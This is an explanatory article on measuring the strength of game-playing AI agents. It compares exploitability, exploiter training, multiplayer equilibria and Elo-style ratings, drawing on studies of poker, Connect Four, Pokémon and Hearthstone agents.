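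Exploitability is less informative in a game such as Connect Four, which has no chance or hidden information. A decent program with one flaw in its opening and a program that plays at random would both lose every game to a perfect opponent that knew how they played. They would therefore have the same exploitability but clearly different ratings.

Milec and colleagues used both ratings and exploitability to test whether decision trees could replace neural networks in programs that learn by playing themselves. For tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Othello and Hex, they saved copies of each program during training, had all the copies play each other and calculated Glicko-2 ratings. For four games with hidden information (two small poker games, Liar's Dice, and the bidding game Goofspiel), they calculated exact exploitability. The decision trees reached lower exploitability than DeepCFR, an established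 neural-network method, in all four.

Kuhn poker and Leduc poker are small enough for this to be calculated exactly. If situations count as different only when the player can tell them apart, a player can face just six in Kuhn poker and 468 in Leduc poker. In Flop5 Hold'em, a simplified Texas hold'em with two betting rounds, a player can face about eight billion.

For larger games, researchers can train a second program, called an exploiter, to beat the agent. Angliss and colleagues did this with their top-rated agents. They trained each exploiter for three million steps, starting from a program that imitated human players because one that began with random moves might win few or no games to learn from.

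Training an exploiter gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, so failing to find a weakness is much weaker evidence than finding one. When the exploiter wins nearly 100% of its games, as the one trained by Angliss and colleagues did, the bound is close to the true value because no opponent could do much better. If that exploiter had stalled at 60%, a better one might still have won every game.

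### Three or more players

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player using it. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium, since nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and all three break even on average.

If the other two players both settle on heads, the player who still chooses at random is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of a dollar per round. This can happen even if the other two don't cheat or talk to each other.

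Everyone choosing heads is also an equilibrium, as is everyone choosing tails. An agent trained to play tails would lose two dollars every round at a table where the others play heads. Liu and colleagues make the same point with driving, where keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria but mixing them is disastrous. They add that equilibria for these games are hard to compute in the worst case.

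Researchers can still calculate how much one player would gain by changing strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. But even if that gain is zero, the agent could lose against different opponents. For a six-player poker program such as Pluribus, winnings against strong human players are easier to interpret.

### What produced the wins

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) notes that Elo uses only the results of games. Two agents can have the same rating even though one chooses better moves, if the other never runs out of time. Against people, a program may also win because it remembers every card or doesn't get tired, and its rating doesn't separate these advantages from good judgement.

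Researchers can separate an agent's advantages by changing one condition at a time. They could slow the agent to human speed, show people a list of the cards already played, or compare games from the start and end of a long session. If removing one advantage lowers the agent's rating by 50 points, researchers need about 770 games with it and 770 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

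A rating also applies only to the conditions in which the agent earned it. Angliss and colleagues compared a Pokémon agent trained with one team to another trained with 30. The one-team agent won 92 of 100 games with the team both had practised, but only 33 of 100 with four teams that neither had seen. It went from about 424 Elo points ahead to 123 behind, although neither program had changed. A new time limit or rule change could also reverse a ranking.

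### The case for a single number

Despite these faults, a rating is public and easy to compute. A site needs only the players' names and results to rate people and programs on the same list, without access to anyone's strategy. Measuring exploitability requires either the agent's strategy or enough games against it to train an exploiter, and nobody can collect millions of games from a human champion.

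Ratings also predict results well within their own pool. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* compared rating systems on eight sets of results. In seven of them, including Scrabble, the best of Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill predicted results better than a multidimensional rating with eight numbers per player. The paper also tested the Elo model statistically and rejected it for all eight sets, but with hundreds of thousands of games, such a test can detect errors too small to matter.

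The reason is a lack of data. A ladder with 10,000 players has about 50 million possible pairings, and most of them never happen. A player's record of 100 games is too small to estimate eight separate numbers reliably. The more complex methods tended to do better only when the data included at least about 1,000 games for every player.

The effect appears in the study's two card and tile games. In Scrabble, where people averaged about 200 games each, Elo's improvement over guessing 50% every time was about 40% larger than the multidimensional rating's. In Hearthstone, an online card game, the multidimensional rating's improvement was about two and a half times Elo's. But the "players" in the Hearthstone data were 27 types of deck, averaging more than 4,600 games each, and both methods were still only slightly better than guessing in that game.

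A league of AI agents resembles the Hearthstone data more than the Scrabble data, because it has few competitors and each can play thousands of games. Multidimensional ratings make more sense there than on a human ladder. A small league can also publish every head-to-head result beside its ratings, so readers can see any cycles.

Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo ratings stop changing when each player's total predicted score equals their actual total. A fitted rating therefore gives the correct average score over the opponents an agent has met, even when agents beat each other in cycles, although its predictions for individual opponents may all be wrong. If the agent keeps meeting the same mix of opponents, the rating will go on predicting its average score.

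Lanctot and colleagues tested how quickly different methods recover the true order of agents from noisy scores on many tasks. They call Elo "a consistently reliable choice" in practice, despite its known theoretical failures. A newer method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, did about as well as Elo on simulated data and significantly better on results from Atari games. The agents competed for scores on separate tasks, so the study is only indirect evidence about card games or ladders.

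The alternatives to a rating also measure only part of an agent's strength. Exploitability measures how an agent does against the opponent best able to beat it, which it may never meet. Nash averaging measures how it does against an equilibrium mixture of the agents in the test. A rating is usually a better predictor of how an agent will do against the next person on a ladder.
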